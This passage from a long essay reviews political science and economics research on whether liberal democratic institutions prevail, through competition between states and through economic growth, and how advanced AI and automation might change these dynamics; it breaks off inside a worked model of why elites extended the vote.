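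This is a fair warning against aiming for a threshold, but MacAskill could easily accept it and still use viatopia as a rough goal. Many of his proposals are liberal, including protections against AI-assisted coups and wide access to AI advisers. The example also does not show that liberal institutions are best, because Goldstein and Salib chose the numbers. If liberal institutions were certain to reach only 15%, a coup with more than a 30% chance of success would have a higher expected value. Their stronger, practical reason for rejecting coups is that people who seize power usually believe their morals are good, and without elections nobody can easily remove them if they are wrong.

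A deeper disagreement is about what markets and votes measure. Goldstein and Salib argue for markets by equating welfare with getting what one prefers, and they acknowledge that their case is weaker if value depends on something else, such as pleasure or friendship. It is weaker still for beings with neither money nor votes. A chicken cannot pay for a larger cage, so a market can be perfectly efficient for its customers while the chicken suffers.

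Liberal societies might correct this through moral progress. Goldstein and Salib argue that people who avoid uncomfortable moral truths must also avoid other people, which puts them at a disadvantage, while anyone who wants to win votes has to face opposing views. The end of slavery in the British Empire fits this account, since campaigners spent decades persuading the public and Parliament. But Goldstein and Salib say this argument depends on open debate favouring true ideas over merely catchy ones. They also say their overall case does not depend much on moral progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill would find that hard to accept, because they think a near-best future is very unlikely unless somebody is actively looking for it.

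### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have both suggested that humanity should undertake a "long reflection", in which people would first make themselves safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be. MacAskill has written that this could be worth spending many centuries on if it came before irreversible steps such as locking in values or spreading to other stars.

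Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies keep changing. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, and growth on that scale would transform society long before the reflection was over. To prevent this, a government might have to ban AI development, space settlement and perhaps growth itself. Goldstein and Salib prefer to hand out property rights in space and let people trade them.

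They consider two gentler versions of the long reflection. In the first, it may have begun centuries ago, because liberal societies already debate their values, but then it is unclear what its supporters want to add. In the second, a superintelligent AI might do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. It would be illiberal for a government to force people to obey the AI's conclusions, but if the AI could only publish and argue for them, people might not be persuaded.

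The objection is strong against a plan to freeze society, but a long reflection could restrict much less. MacAskill is concerned about irreversible steps, and most economic growth does not require them. Liberal governments have already agreed to limits of this kind. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the moon or any other celestial body as territory, and the United States and its allies signed it without giving up markets or elections.

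Goldstein and Salib's own argument from error correction gives them a reason to support such limits. Voters can correct a bad decision only if it can still be undone, and a permanent division of space among the first companies to reach it might be impossible to undo. They rely on later trade to correct it. Trade could move the resources to people who would use them more productively, but the first owners would keep the proceeds unless a government was strong enough to tax them.

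## Selection by competition between states

Liberal institutions could spread through what social scientists call selection, even if no ruler cared about their benefits to society. If these institutions made states stronger, liberal states would tend to outlast or conquer their rivals, and other governments would copy them.

### What selection requires

Selection among states needs four conditions:

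1. States differ in their institutions.
2. Institutions persist from one generation to the next, or other states copy them.
3. Some institutions make a state more likely to survive or to attract imitators.
4. The conditions that make those institutions useful change more slowly than selection works.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a continent has two kinds of state, A and B, and that conquest and imitation raise the ratio of A to B by 1% a year:

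next year's ratio = this year's ratio × 1.01.

For form of government A to grow from 10% of all states to 90%, the ratio of A states to other states has to rise 81-fold. This takes about 440 years if A's advantage is 1% a year, and 90 years if it is 5%. If the advantage is 1% but a new weapon or trade route removes it after a century, A will have reached only 23%. A stronger form of government can therefore fail to prevail because its advantage doesn't last long enough.

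### Why societies struggle to refuse a powerful technology

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, the theory that economic and military competition confines societies to a narrow range of paths, even though people make real choices along the way. He was answering historians of technology who had studied inventions such as the bicycle closely and found that many designs had once been possible. Dafoe accepts their findings but thinks they depend on the scale of the study, because war is rare in the daily life of a workshop, while almost every society has to fight one over several centuries.

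In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe responded to an older saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He said that a community can live however it likes for a while, but it needs resources to keep or spread its way of life, so it has to compete economically. Sooner or later it also faces a military threat. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

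Rulers can foresee a defeat and reform to avoid it, so selection can work with few actual wars. This also makes the theory harder to test, because a government that builds railways out of fear of its neighbours looks much like one that builds them because railways are fashionable.

Dafoe chose Japan as a case in which the pressure was easy to see. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until, he says, they forgot how. Historians doubt that Japan gave up guns so completely, since many farmers kept them to scare animals off their crops, but its weapons certainly fell far behind Europe's. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and the new government began learning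 everything it could from the West. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out for two centuries only because it was an island.

Japan's case is much better evidence about technology than about liberty, because its 1889 constitution left sovereignty and command of the armed forces with the emperor.

### Bertram's repair of Marx

The same mechanism can supply the step that Elster found missing from Marx's theory. In a 1990 article in New Left Review, the philosopher Christopher Bertram proposed that competition between societies makes their property relations suit their productive forces. A society whose property relations hold back production becomes poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Either the neighbours conquer it and impose their own property relations, or its rulers change its property relations to avoid conquest.

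Prussia's reforms fit this account. Within five years of the defeat at Jena, the king's ministers had abolished serfdom and taken away most of the guilds' powers. Critics had attacked both institutions for decades, but the defeat made reform urgent.

Bertram's version changes Marx's theory in two ways. First, Marx expected class conflict within societies to drive history, whereas in Bertram's version much of the pressure comes from outside. Second, competition rewards only production that a state can turn into power, so a society could produce more leisure, better housing and cleaner air than its neighbours and still lose to them. The mechanism does not imply that socialism is the next stage of history or that liberal capitalism is the final one.

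### How the territorial state displaced its rivals

Europe is the best-known case of selection among forms of government. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, Spruyt (1994) asks why one of the three forms that competed for the profits of long-distance trade around 1300 prevailed over the other two.

| Form | Examples | One authority at home? | Fixed borders? | What happened to it |
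|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial state | France, England | Yes | Yes | Became the standard form |
| City-state | Venice, Florence | Only in part | Yes | Declined slowly until Napoleon absorbed the last ones in Italy |
| City-league | The Hansa | No | No | Had lost its importance by about 1650 |

The Hansa was a league of 160 to 200 trading towns that dominated commerce in northern Europe. No town trusted the others enough to let them set common rules. The Dutch members were supposed to use Cologne's weights and measures but profited from manipulating their own, and the league never agreed on a currency. French kings, by contrast, cut the number of mints in their realm from about three hundred to thirty by the early fourteenth century. The kings gained from this because trade brought them revenue and the support of the towns.

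The league was also an unreliable partner abroad, because it could not bind its own members to agreements. When it made peace with England in 1437, its Prussian towns refused to sign, yet the league insisted that they receive the trading privileges England had granted in return. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to know which ships could claim those privileges. The league refused because it feared England would make separate deals with individual towns.

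A king could speak for all his subjects within a known border, so other rulers preferred to deal with kings. According to Spruyt, the princes who negotiated the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 refused to recognise the Hansa, although they admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as independent cities. All three were much weaker than the league had been in its prime, but each had borders and a government that could sign for it.

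War alone doesn't explain why territorial states prevailed over city-states and city leagues. In the middle of the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France, and Genoa may have been able to raise 40,000 soldiers as early as 1295. No single defeat destroyed the Hansa, and dozens of tiny German principalities survived into the nineteenth century. Spruyt argues that territorial states won wars in the long run because they had already unified their economies, and that recognition by other states protected small states that couldn't defend themselves. The territorial form also spread because some Hanseatic towns put themselves under the protection of a territorial ruler and German princes copied the administration of larger states.

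Spruyt claims only that the territorial state did better than the two available alternatives, not that it was the best possible form. He accepts that new trade routes, better ships and the migration of herring may have hurt the Hansa. Still, the case meets the conditions for selection unusually well, because Europe had several forms at once, rulers could see and copy what their rivals did, and the contest lasted about 350 years.

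Competition between states did not select for liberty. Successful states included both absolute monarchies, as in France, and monarchies that governed with a parliament, as in England. Both had one central authority and fixed borders. Outside Europe, local rulers often had even less choice. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* describes how the European form was "transplanted globally", in a much shorter time and under heavy external pressure. Many colonies became independent with the borders and ministries of a European state but without a lasting elected government.

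Liberal states can use recognition to promote liberal institutions when they control it. The European Union admits only democracies, which gave governments in Spain, Portugal and later Eastern Europe a strong reason to become and remain democratic. But the EU is better at setting conditions for entry than at enforcing them afterwards. Hungary, for example, remained a member throughout the years V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy.

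### Ten thousand years of weapons

Japan and the Hansa are single cases that scholars chose because they are instructive. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) looks for a general pattern in military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. It uses Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record facts about past societies. The sample covers 373 societies in 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres square.

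The researchers recorded whether each society used each of 46 military technologies on a significant scale. These included metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. The researchers combined the results into one score for each society, then tested which facts about each century best predicted the scores in the next.

A society's previous score was by far the strongest predictor. The table lists the other predictors and how many standard deviations the technology score changes when each rises by one standard deviation.

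| Predictor | How the study measured it | Effect a century later |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | Whether ironworking and mounted warfare had reached the area | 0.047 |
| World population | Estimated number of people alive | 0.039 |
| Cultural similarity | Military technology of societies with related languages | 0.037 |
| Central location | Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
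| Farm productivity | Yield of the main starchy crop per hectare | 0.020 |

These effects look small, but they accumulate over many centuries. The result for farming is the least secure, because it disappeared in some of the checks. The effect of world population fits an older theory that more people means more inventors, and that each invention makes others possible:

growth of technology = *k* × world population × existing technology,

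where *k* is a constant.

A society's later military technology depended on the network of contact and rivalry around it. The most surprising result was that the size of its population and territory had no detectable effect, and neither did the sophistication of its government, infrastructure or money. Arabia, for example, had only small states in the early first millennium, but by about 300 CE it had adopted much of the military equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade tied it to the Roman and Persian empires.

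Turchin and colleagues also found convergence in the strict sense, as Dafoe's theory predicts. The first areas to share ten or more military technologies with another area did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more areas joined them over the following millennia. But societies with the same weapons did not converge on a form of government. For example, Ottoman sultans, Chinese emperors and the Venetian republic all used gunpowder.

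The study does not directly measure wars or how long states survived, so it can't separate fear of attack from the ordinary exchange of ideas. It also counts a weapon the same whether a society invented it, copied it or received it from a conqueror. Once the researchers allowed for the other factors, being close to a well-armed society had no clear effect, which fits poorly with the idea that states mainly copy the neighbours who threaten them. Turchin and colleagues present their causal conclusions as provisional.

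### Do liberal states win?

Democracies' record in war looks like good evidence that liberal institutions make states stronger. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three quarters of their wars since 1816. They won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which another state attacked them. Dictatorships won 60% and 34%, respectively.

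Reiter and Stam offered two main explanations. Elected leaders expect to lose office if they lose a war, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Soldiers from democracies seem to fight with more initiative. David Lake had suggested in 1992 that democracies are richer because their rulers take less from the economy, and that democracies support one another in large coalitions. Reiter and Stam found little evidence for either idea.

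The two explanations they favoured have different consequences for selection. Caution keeps a democracy out of disastrous wars, but it does not help against an invader. The 63% figure is therefore more relevant, because states that attack usually choose their targets carefully.

Critics doubt that democracies have an advantage in war. Michael Desch argued in 2002 that democracies often won because they were larger and richer than their opponents or had strong allies. The Second World War counts as a victory for the democracies, although the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany. Alexander Downes (2009) added wars that ended in a draw and did not count countries that joined a war late as initiators. With these changes, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. The debate rests on a few dozen cases, so choices about which wars to include and how to classify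 countries matter a great deal.

In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), the Israeli historian Azar Gat makes a broader argument about luck. He distinguishes the communist powers, whose economies failed, from Germany and Japan, which were capitalist, authoritarian and highly efficient. He argues that Germany and Japan lost mainly because they were medium-sized countries fighting a continent-sized one. The United States was stronger than the next two powers combined for most of the twentieth century, so whichever side it joined was likely to win. Germany had forced Russia out of the First World War by the spring of 1918, but the arrival of some two million American soldiers made a German victory in the west practically impossible.

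The size of the United States was arguably not just luck, since its political and religious freedom helped to attract the immigrants who made it so powerful. But free land and high wages attracted them too, and the same institutions could not have turned New Zealand into a superpower. Gat's argument also means that we should not count 1918 and 1945 as separate proofs of liberal strength, because the same large country tipped the balance both times. China has four times as many people as the United States, so size may not favour the liberal side in future.

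There is better evidence that representative government can make a state stronger by improving its finances. England had only about 40% of France's population but fought it on roughly equal terms. Spruyt cites work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on how England borrowed at lower rates and so fought wars at considerably less cost. Parliament gained control over taxes and spending after 1688. This made it hard for the king to default on his debts, so lenders could trust his promises to repay.

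A similar pattern may have continued after 1945. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, compares states that had strong allies and faced military pressure. Autocracies raised taxes quickly but did not build lasting fiscal institutions. Democracies at first cut taxes and moved money into social spending, but they collected more tax in the long run.

Competition can also protect people by giving them somewhere else to go. When the French crown persecuted its Protestants, many took their skills to the Netherlands, England and Prussia, and Jewish merchants similarly moved from Antwerp to Amsterdam. Spruyt suggests that European rulers could exploit their subjects less freely than the rulers of a large empire could, because the subjects might leave for a rival state. This is close to Kant's argument that oppression weakens a ruler against his neighbours. The option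 to leave protects only people whose departure would hurt the state and whom the state cannot stop at the border.

### Is selection fast and clear enough?

J. C. Sharman, who studies international relations at Cambridge, doubts that war selects states as efficiently as these theories require. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019) he argues that Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the large Asian powers before the late eighteenth century. Portuguese and Dutch traders often operated with the permission of local rulers. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay compensation and ask the emperor's pardon.

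Sharman also thinks that governments find it hard to learn from war. Major wars are rare and victory can have many causes, so a general may credit a new musket for a battle that disease or bad weather decided. Without learning, selection works only if weak states regularly disappear, but badly run states often survive for centuries. The Ottoman Empire lost territory for more than two hundred years before it fell in 1922.

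Selection by conquest has become even weaker since 1945. Conquest has eliminated hardly any recognised states since then, and South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only seven months. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot, but that governments still make large reforms when they fear falling behind an adversary. With so few conquests, selection now depends mostly on imitation and economic rivalry, and governments can copy a rival's industry without adopting its legal institutions.

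In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg raises a different difficulty. He accepts for the sake of argument that every important social practice spread because it was adaptive, and asks how this would help explain a particular practice. Biologists can usually look for a few constant pressures, such as the need to find food or avoid predators. Stories about selection in society are easy to invent and difficult to confirm, because the number of possible pressures is almost unlimited, they often work in opposite directions, and researchers can't run experiments on whole countries.

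The success of the United States illustrates the problem. Elections, property rights, two protective oceans, coal and oil, immigration and a large internal market could all have helped. With only one such case to study, observers can plausibly credit either its constitution or its geography for its success in competition with other states.

Bagg does think selection supports a few broad conclusions. Effective weapons and hierarchical states were bound to spread once they existed, because someone would eventually use them for conquest, and others would have to imitate them or submit. But he warns that an adaptive practice only has to be good at spreading, and may not benefit society or even anyone at all. Persuading individual governments to give up a harmful practice will rarely end it, because others will continue and gain an advantage. Stopping it requires changing the conditions that make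 it advantageous. States did something like this with mercenaries and piracy, which Spruyt says they phased out because private violence did not fit a system in which only sovereign governments dealt with one another.

### When liberty adds to power

Competition between states selects for power, so it favours liberty only while liberty makes a state more powerful. Where it has done so, the state needed something that free people could provide or withhold. The English crown needed lenders, and the Dutch Republic gained from merchants and craftsmen who could have settled elsewhere. Mass armies later gave rulers a reason to extend the vote. A government that could pay for and fight its wars without these people would lose little strength by oppressing them, and a single dominant power would have no rival to exploit its weakness.

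Advanced AI could change which states are powerful without making liberty more useful to them. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity, which affected almost every part of military activity rather than producing one decisive weapon. They argue that such technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. For AI, this would presumably mean chips, power stations and skilled engineers. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so this competition could strengthen both a liberal state and an authoritarian one.

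## Economic growth and democracy

Technology might also make countries alike without pressure from rival states. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the American economist Clark Kerr and three colleagues argued that industrial technology creates similar needs wherever people use it. Factories and power stations need engineers, clerks and machinists, who need schools to train them and cities to live in. As work becomes more skilled, managers depend more on their workers' willing cooperation. Kerr and his colleagues therefore expected communist and capitalist countries to move towards "pluralistic industrialism", in which the state, managers and organised groups such as unions share power. This is a broader category than liberal democracy, but it excludes rule by a party that controls everything.

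### What converged in the Soviet Union

Soviet society came to resemble Western society in its jobs, schools and towns. Between 1926 and 1989 the share of Soviet citizens living in towns rose from 18% to 66%, and farming's share of the workforce fell from about four fifths to about one fifth. Roughly half of adults could not read in 1926, but by the 1970s most young people were finishing secondary school.

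Political power did not spread in the same way. The Communist Party chose the factory managers, private firms were illegal, and unions could not call strikes. The British sociologist John Goldthorpe argued in 1964 that even Soviet inequality depended on political decisions rather than technology. Stalin had widened wage gaps in the 1930s, and his successors narrowed them.

The Soviet Union first held contested national elections in 1989 and broke up two years later. In *Economic Development and Democracy*, Treisman (2020) counts the successor states as evidence for the older theory, because almost all fifteen were more democratic than they had been thirty years before. But Estonia and Belarus both inherited Soviet factories, mass schooling and large urban populations, and only Estonia is now a liberal democracy. Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994.

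### Does wealth create democracies or protect them?

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that a richer country is more likely to "sustain democracy". His article became the best-known statement of modernization theory, which holds that economic development brings about the social changes that democracy needs.

In the two-state model described earlier, Lipset's claim could mean that growth raises *p*, the yearly chance that an autocracy democratizes, or that it lowers *q*, the yearly chance that a democracy fails. Either would make democracy more common among rich countries, but only the first implies that trade and investment should help to end a dictatorship that is getting richer. If wealth only lowers *q*, democracy has to arrive for some other reason, such as a lost war, and wealth then helps it to last.

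Przeworski and Limongi separated the two effects in *Modernization* (1997). They studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil, and counted how often regimes fell at each level of income. The last column of the table applies the formula *p* / (*p* + *q*) to their results.

| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Years of dictatorship observed | Dictatorships that democratized, per year | Democracies that fell, per year | Long-run share of democracies |
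|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 915 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 727 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 290 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 186 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 122 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 78 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 32 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Over 7,000 | 30 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |

A democracy in the poorest group had an expected life of eight years. The richest democracy to collapse was Argentina's, at an income of $6,055 per person. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none collapsed, whereas 39 of the 69 poorer democracies did.

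Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships became less stable as incomes rose to about $6,000, then more stable again. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships grew for long enough to reach $4,115, the income at which democracy became the more likely regime. Some of these fell soon afterwards, but others lasted for years, including the Soviet Union, which passed that level in 1971, and Singapore, which passed it in 1972. They concluded that growth does not produce democracies, although wealth helps existing ones survive.

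They also warned against crediting growth with every transition in a growing country. Taiwan was poor in 1961 and rich when it became a democracy in the mid-1990s. But if its dictatorship had faced a 2% risk each year of falling for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about a 50% chance of falling by then.

One tentative explanation for why rich democracies survive is that people have less to gain from overthrowing them and more to lose. A faction that seizes power can take everything instead of a share, but extra money matters less to people who are already comfortable. Fighting for power would also destroy more in a rich country, which would then take longer to recover.

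### A longer record

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, pointed out that this reasoning applies to dictators too. If extra money means less to the rich, a dictator in a rich country has less reason to risk a fight to keep everything. So if the explanation is right, growth should help create democracies as well as protect them.

They also objected that the figures for rich dictatorships come from very few cases. The 3.3% in the last row of the table is based on one transition in 30 years of observation. If growth had already turned most dictatorships into democracies at lower incomes, few would be left to observe at higher ones. Much of this had already happened by 1950, since 17 of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000 were already democracies.

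Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. Before 1925, a country with an income of $1,000 had almost no chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, while one with $3,500 had a chance of more than 20%. After 1945, according to their reported coefficients, the same difference in income raised the chance only from about 2.2% to 2.6%. They attributed part of this weak postwar effect to Soviet control of Eastern Europe. When they left out the Soviet-controlled countries, the estimated effect of income on the stability of dictatorships roughly doubled, though it was still small compared with its effect on the stability of democracies.

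Growth accompanied democratization in the nineteenth century. However, most of the countries involved were in Western Europe or had been settled by Western Europeans, and something else in their history might have made them both rich and democratic.

### What a country fixed effect removes

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tried to rule out such historical causes. Their main equation, in words, is:

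democracy now = *a* × democracy five years ago + *g* × income five years ago + country constant + year constant + chance.

*g* measures the effect of income, which enters as a logarithm. The country constant, called a fixed effect, represents everything about a country that does not change during the study, such as its geography or colonial past.

Their 2007 draft explains the idea with the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but differences that go back centuries could explain both. With a fixed effect for each country, the comparison is between Colombia and its own past. If income matters, Colombia should become more democratic than usual when it becomes richer than usual.

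Comparing countries with each other can give a different answer from tracking each country over time. In a hypothetical case, Country A's income doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 and its democracy score stays at 0.9, while Country B's income doubles from $2,000 to $4,000 and its score stays at 0.3. Comparing the two countries suggests that wealth goes with democracy, but neither became more democratic as it grew.

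In data for 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, *g* is 0.072 without country fixed effects, so 10% more income goes with a score about 0.007 higher on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. With fixed effects, *g* falls to 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no effect when they used only the changes in income predicted by past savings or by trading partners' incomes.

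Their own explanation starts around 1500, when most societies were undemocratic and incomes differed little. Societies then took different paths, some leading to both wealth and democracy and others to neither. Among former European colonies, the link between income and democracy disappears once they allow for population density in 1500, the date of independence and early limits on the executive. Treisman doubts that events so long ago can explain so much. He calculates that the death rate of early European settlers, a standard measure of a colony's early institutions, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in democracy among former colonies today.

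Fixed effects also have a drawback. Switzerland already has the highest possible democracy score, so its score cannot rise however rich it gets, and including such countries pulls the estimate towards zero. A working paper, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that the method must produce insignificant results. Five years may also be too short a period for growth to affect politics.

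### When the dictator leaves

In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) kept the country fixed effects but looked at longer periods. He too found no effect of income on democracy across all countries between 1960 and 2000, even over twenty years. He then extended the data back to 1820 and looked only at countries that were not yet democracies. Income still made no clear difference over one or five years, but it did over ten, fifteen and twenty. In the twenty-year data, doubling a country's income eventually raises its democracy score by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

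He explains the delay by the time it takes for dictators to leave office. Under Francisco Franco, between 1939 and 1975, Spanish incomes quadrupled and the number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million, but Spain remained a dictatorship. It became a full democracy within a few years of his death. Over ten-year periods, the effect of income is more than three times as large when a leader has recently left as when he has stayed. New leaders are more likely to try reforms, while those who have held power for decades are mostly the ones who refused to. Rapid growth also helps a dictator stay in office, so it can delay democracy in the short run while making it more likely later.

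Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income rose above $6,000 a head in 1990 dollars. In 16 cases the country became more democratic in the decade after the dictator left. The average gain was 8.1 points on the 21-point Polity scale, compared with 1.1 for undemocratic countries in general. But these cases are not all independent, since the communist leaders of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all fell within about two years as Soviet support ended. Hitler's rule ended because foreign armies conquered Germany.

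Treisman's 2020 review, which uses several definitions of democracy, finds that an autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within twenty years. For liberal democracy, the difference is only 23 points. Growth therefore seems to promote elections more than rights and legal limits on rulers.

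### Democracy's effect on income

The causal link could also run from democracy to wealth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) finds that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. The paper allows for earlier changes in income, because countries often democratize during a slump and might have recovered under any government. It finds similar results when it uses regional waves of democratization to predict which countries would change regime. It suggests that democracies grow faster because they have more investment and schooling, better public services and less unrest.

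Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019), a post on an economics blog, compares the 20% gain with the income gap between democracies and other countries. The average income in the study was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. A 20% gain would raise $2,074 to only about $2,490, so democracy explains very little of the gap. Spread over 25 years, the gain is about 0.7% a year, which a ruler or voter could easily miss.

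A partial transition to democracy may bring no economic gain. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, applied the same approach to about 170 countries up to 2024 and found that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, reduce income per head by about 20%. A dictator who wants growth might therefore have an economic reason not to start democratizing unless he is willing to finish.

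### Singapore, the Gulf states and China

According to Treisman, the only countries that had ever had incomes above about $25,000 per person by 2016 were developed democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore.

Singapore is the hardest case for modernization theory. Przeworski and Limongi calculated that a country with its 1990 income had a 99% chance of being a democracy. Its population is highly educated and urban, and it has changed prime minister three times since independence without becoming a democracy. But Singapore is a single small state, so it shows that a rich autocracy is possible, not that many countries could follow its example.

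The Gulf states are easier to reconcile with the theory. Treisman argues that they became rich without modernizing. They have little manufacturing, fewer women in paid work and less schooling than other countries with similar incomes, and their rulers can rely on oil revenue instead of taxes. Since 1973, the link between income and democracy has disappeared in some years when the big oil producers are included, but it stays fairly strong without them. Leaving them out is reasonable if industrial society is what produces democracy, but then income itself is not the cause.

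China has modernized, and about two thirds of its people live in cities. Treisman did not consider it an exception, because its income per person in 2016 was below $15,000, a level at which many countries are autocracies. Even if that income has grown by 5% a year since then, it would be slightly below $25,000 today, but could pass that level soon.

Treisman's theory about leaders has already had one test in China. On the income scale he used for his 21 dictators, China seems to have passed $6,000 under Hu Jintao, who handed over power in 2012 and 2013. Over the next decade his successor, Xi Jinping, abolished the limit on presidential terms and tightened censorship. Five of Treisman's 21 cases also saw no improvement, so one more does not refute the theory, but China has more people than all the successful cases combined.

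### Backsliding in rich countries

Recent cases cast doubt on the finding that rich democracies survive, which had looked the most secure of these findings. Argentina's $6,055 is a little over $18,000 in today's dollars. Hungary and Türkiye were both above the equivalent level when V-Dem reclassified them as electoral autocracies. The United States, which is far above it, has lost its place among V-Dem's liberal democracies.

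Whether this refutes Przeworski and Limongi depends on what counts as the end of a democracy. If a country remains a democracy as long as the opposition can win an election and take office, Hungary was still one when Orbán lost power. Wealth may then protect elections much better than it protects courts, newspapers and minorities. Treisman's figures also suggest this. Higher income clearly helps electoral democracies survive for twenty years. For liberal democracies, his estimates of the effect of income are slightly negative over one, five and ten years, and the positive estimate over twenty years rests on only 57 observations.

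Berman (2026) argues in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* that Lipset's generation never thought wealth alone was enough for democracy. They valued growth because it tended to create a large middle class, give poor families a realistic hope of rising, and bring people into contact with others who voted differently. Berman thinks growth no longer does this in much of the rich world, especially in the United States, where inequality has risen and people increasingly live among others who share their politics.

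Germany is Berman's main historical example, because it was the leading industrial power in Europe before 1914 and still lost its democracy in 1933. Przeworski and Limongi estimate that its income per person was then about $1,500 in 1985 dollars, well within the range where democracies often fail. Because Germany was poor by later standards, it is weak evidence that a country as rich as today's United States could lose electoral democracy.

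### Growth that comes from machines

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that the political effects of growth depend on which workers the technology of the time needs. Early British factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled labourers. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% in 1845, and property owners feared what poor voters would do with a majority. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, unadjusted for inflation, and owners had less to fear from voters who were fairly comfortable. Since then, computers have favoured the highly skilled and widened the pay gap again.

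If AI systems did most of the work, average income could rise while most people earned less. Suppose a country has an average income of $20,000 per person, of which 60%, or $12,000, comes from work. Automation then triples average income to $60,000 but cuts the share from work to 10%, or $6,000. A formula based on average income would predict more democracy, even though average earnings from work had halved.

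Studies of income and democracy measure changes that usually came together, including skilled jobs, schooling and cities. Those changes might not come together in an automated economy, so the results are a poor guide to one. The Gulf states may be a better comparison than South Korea or Spain. Von Knebel expects educated workers to lose much of their economic value, which would remove one reason elites supported mass schooling. But a country that automated today would start with an educated population, and people would not forget what they had learned or stop caring about their rights when they lost their jobs.

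Przeworski and Limongi's explanation for the survival of rich democracies might still apply, because it depends on what people could gain by seizing power rather than on who does the work. If everyone lived well on a share of what the machines produced, most people would have little reason to fight over the rest. But the income would have to be widely shared, and seizing power would have to remain destructive. A small group that took over with automated police might leave the factories and data centres undamaged.

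The economic benefit of democracy could also shrink. Investors would still want protection from rulers who might seize their property, but schooling would add less to output if machines did the skilled work. A dictator who refused to democratize would then give up less growth than today.

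## Why rulers share power, and what automation would change

Economic growth may lead people to demand the vote, but those in power still have to grant it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote, even though they could expect poorer voters to tax them, because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

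### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose a country's elites earn 70 a year and the masses earn 30. A revolt would destroy half of all income, but the masses would keep the other 50 every year from then on, and the elites would get nothing. The masses can revolt only in about one year out of ten, when a bad harvest or a lost war gives them an opening. They value next year's income at 95% of this year's, so a permanent income is worth 20 times its yearly amount:

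value of *y* a year for ever = *y* / (1 − 0.95) = 20*y*.

The masses' present income is therefore worth 600 to them, and a revolt is worth 1,000, so in a dangerous year the elites have to offer them something to prevent one.

They could offer money. Suppose they hand over their entire 70 this year and promise to do it again in every later year in which a revolt is possible. The masses can believe that promise, because they will be able to punish the elites for breaking it. They cannot believe a promise to pay in the safe years. The offer is worth their present income, plus this year's payment, plus the payments they can expect in future:

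600 + 70 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 70) / 0.05 = 803.

Even this very generous offer is worth less than the 1,000 that a revolt is worth to the masses. A transfer of only 20 a year would be worth as much as the revolt if they could count on it every year. The vote lets them count on it because a poor majority can then set the taxes itself.

| What happens in a dangerous year | Masses' income | Value to the masses |
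|---|---|---|
| The elites concede nothing | 30 a year | 600 |
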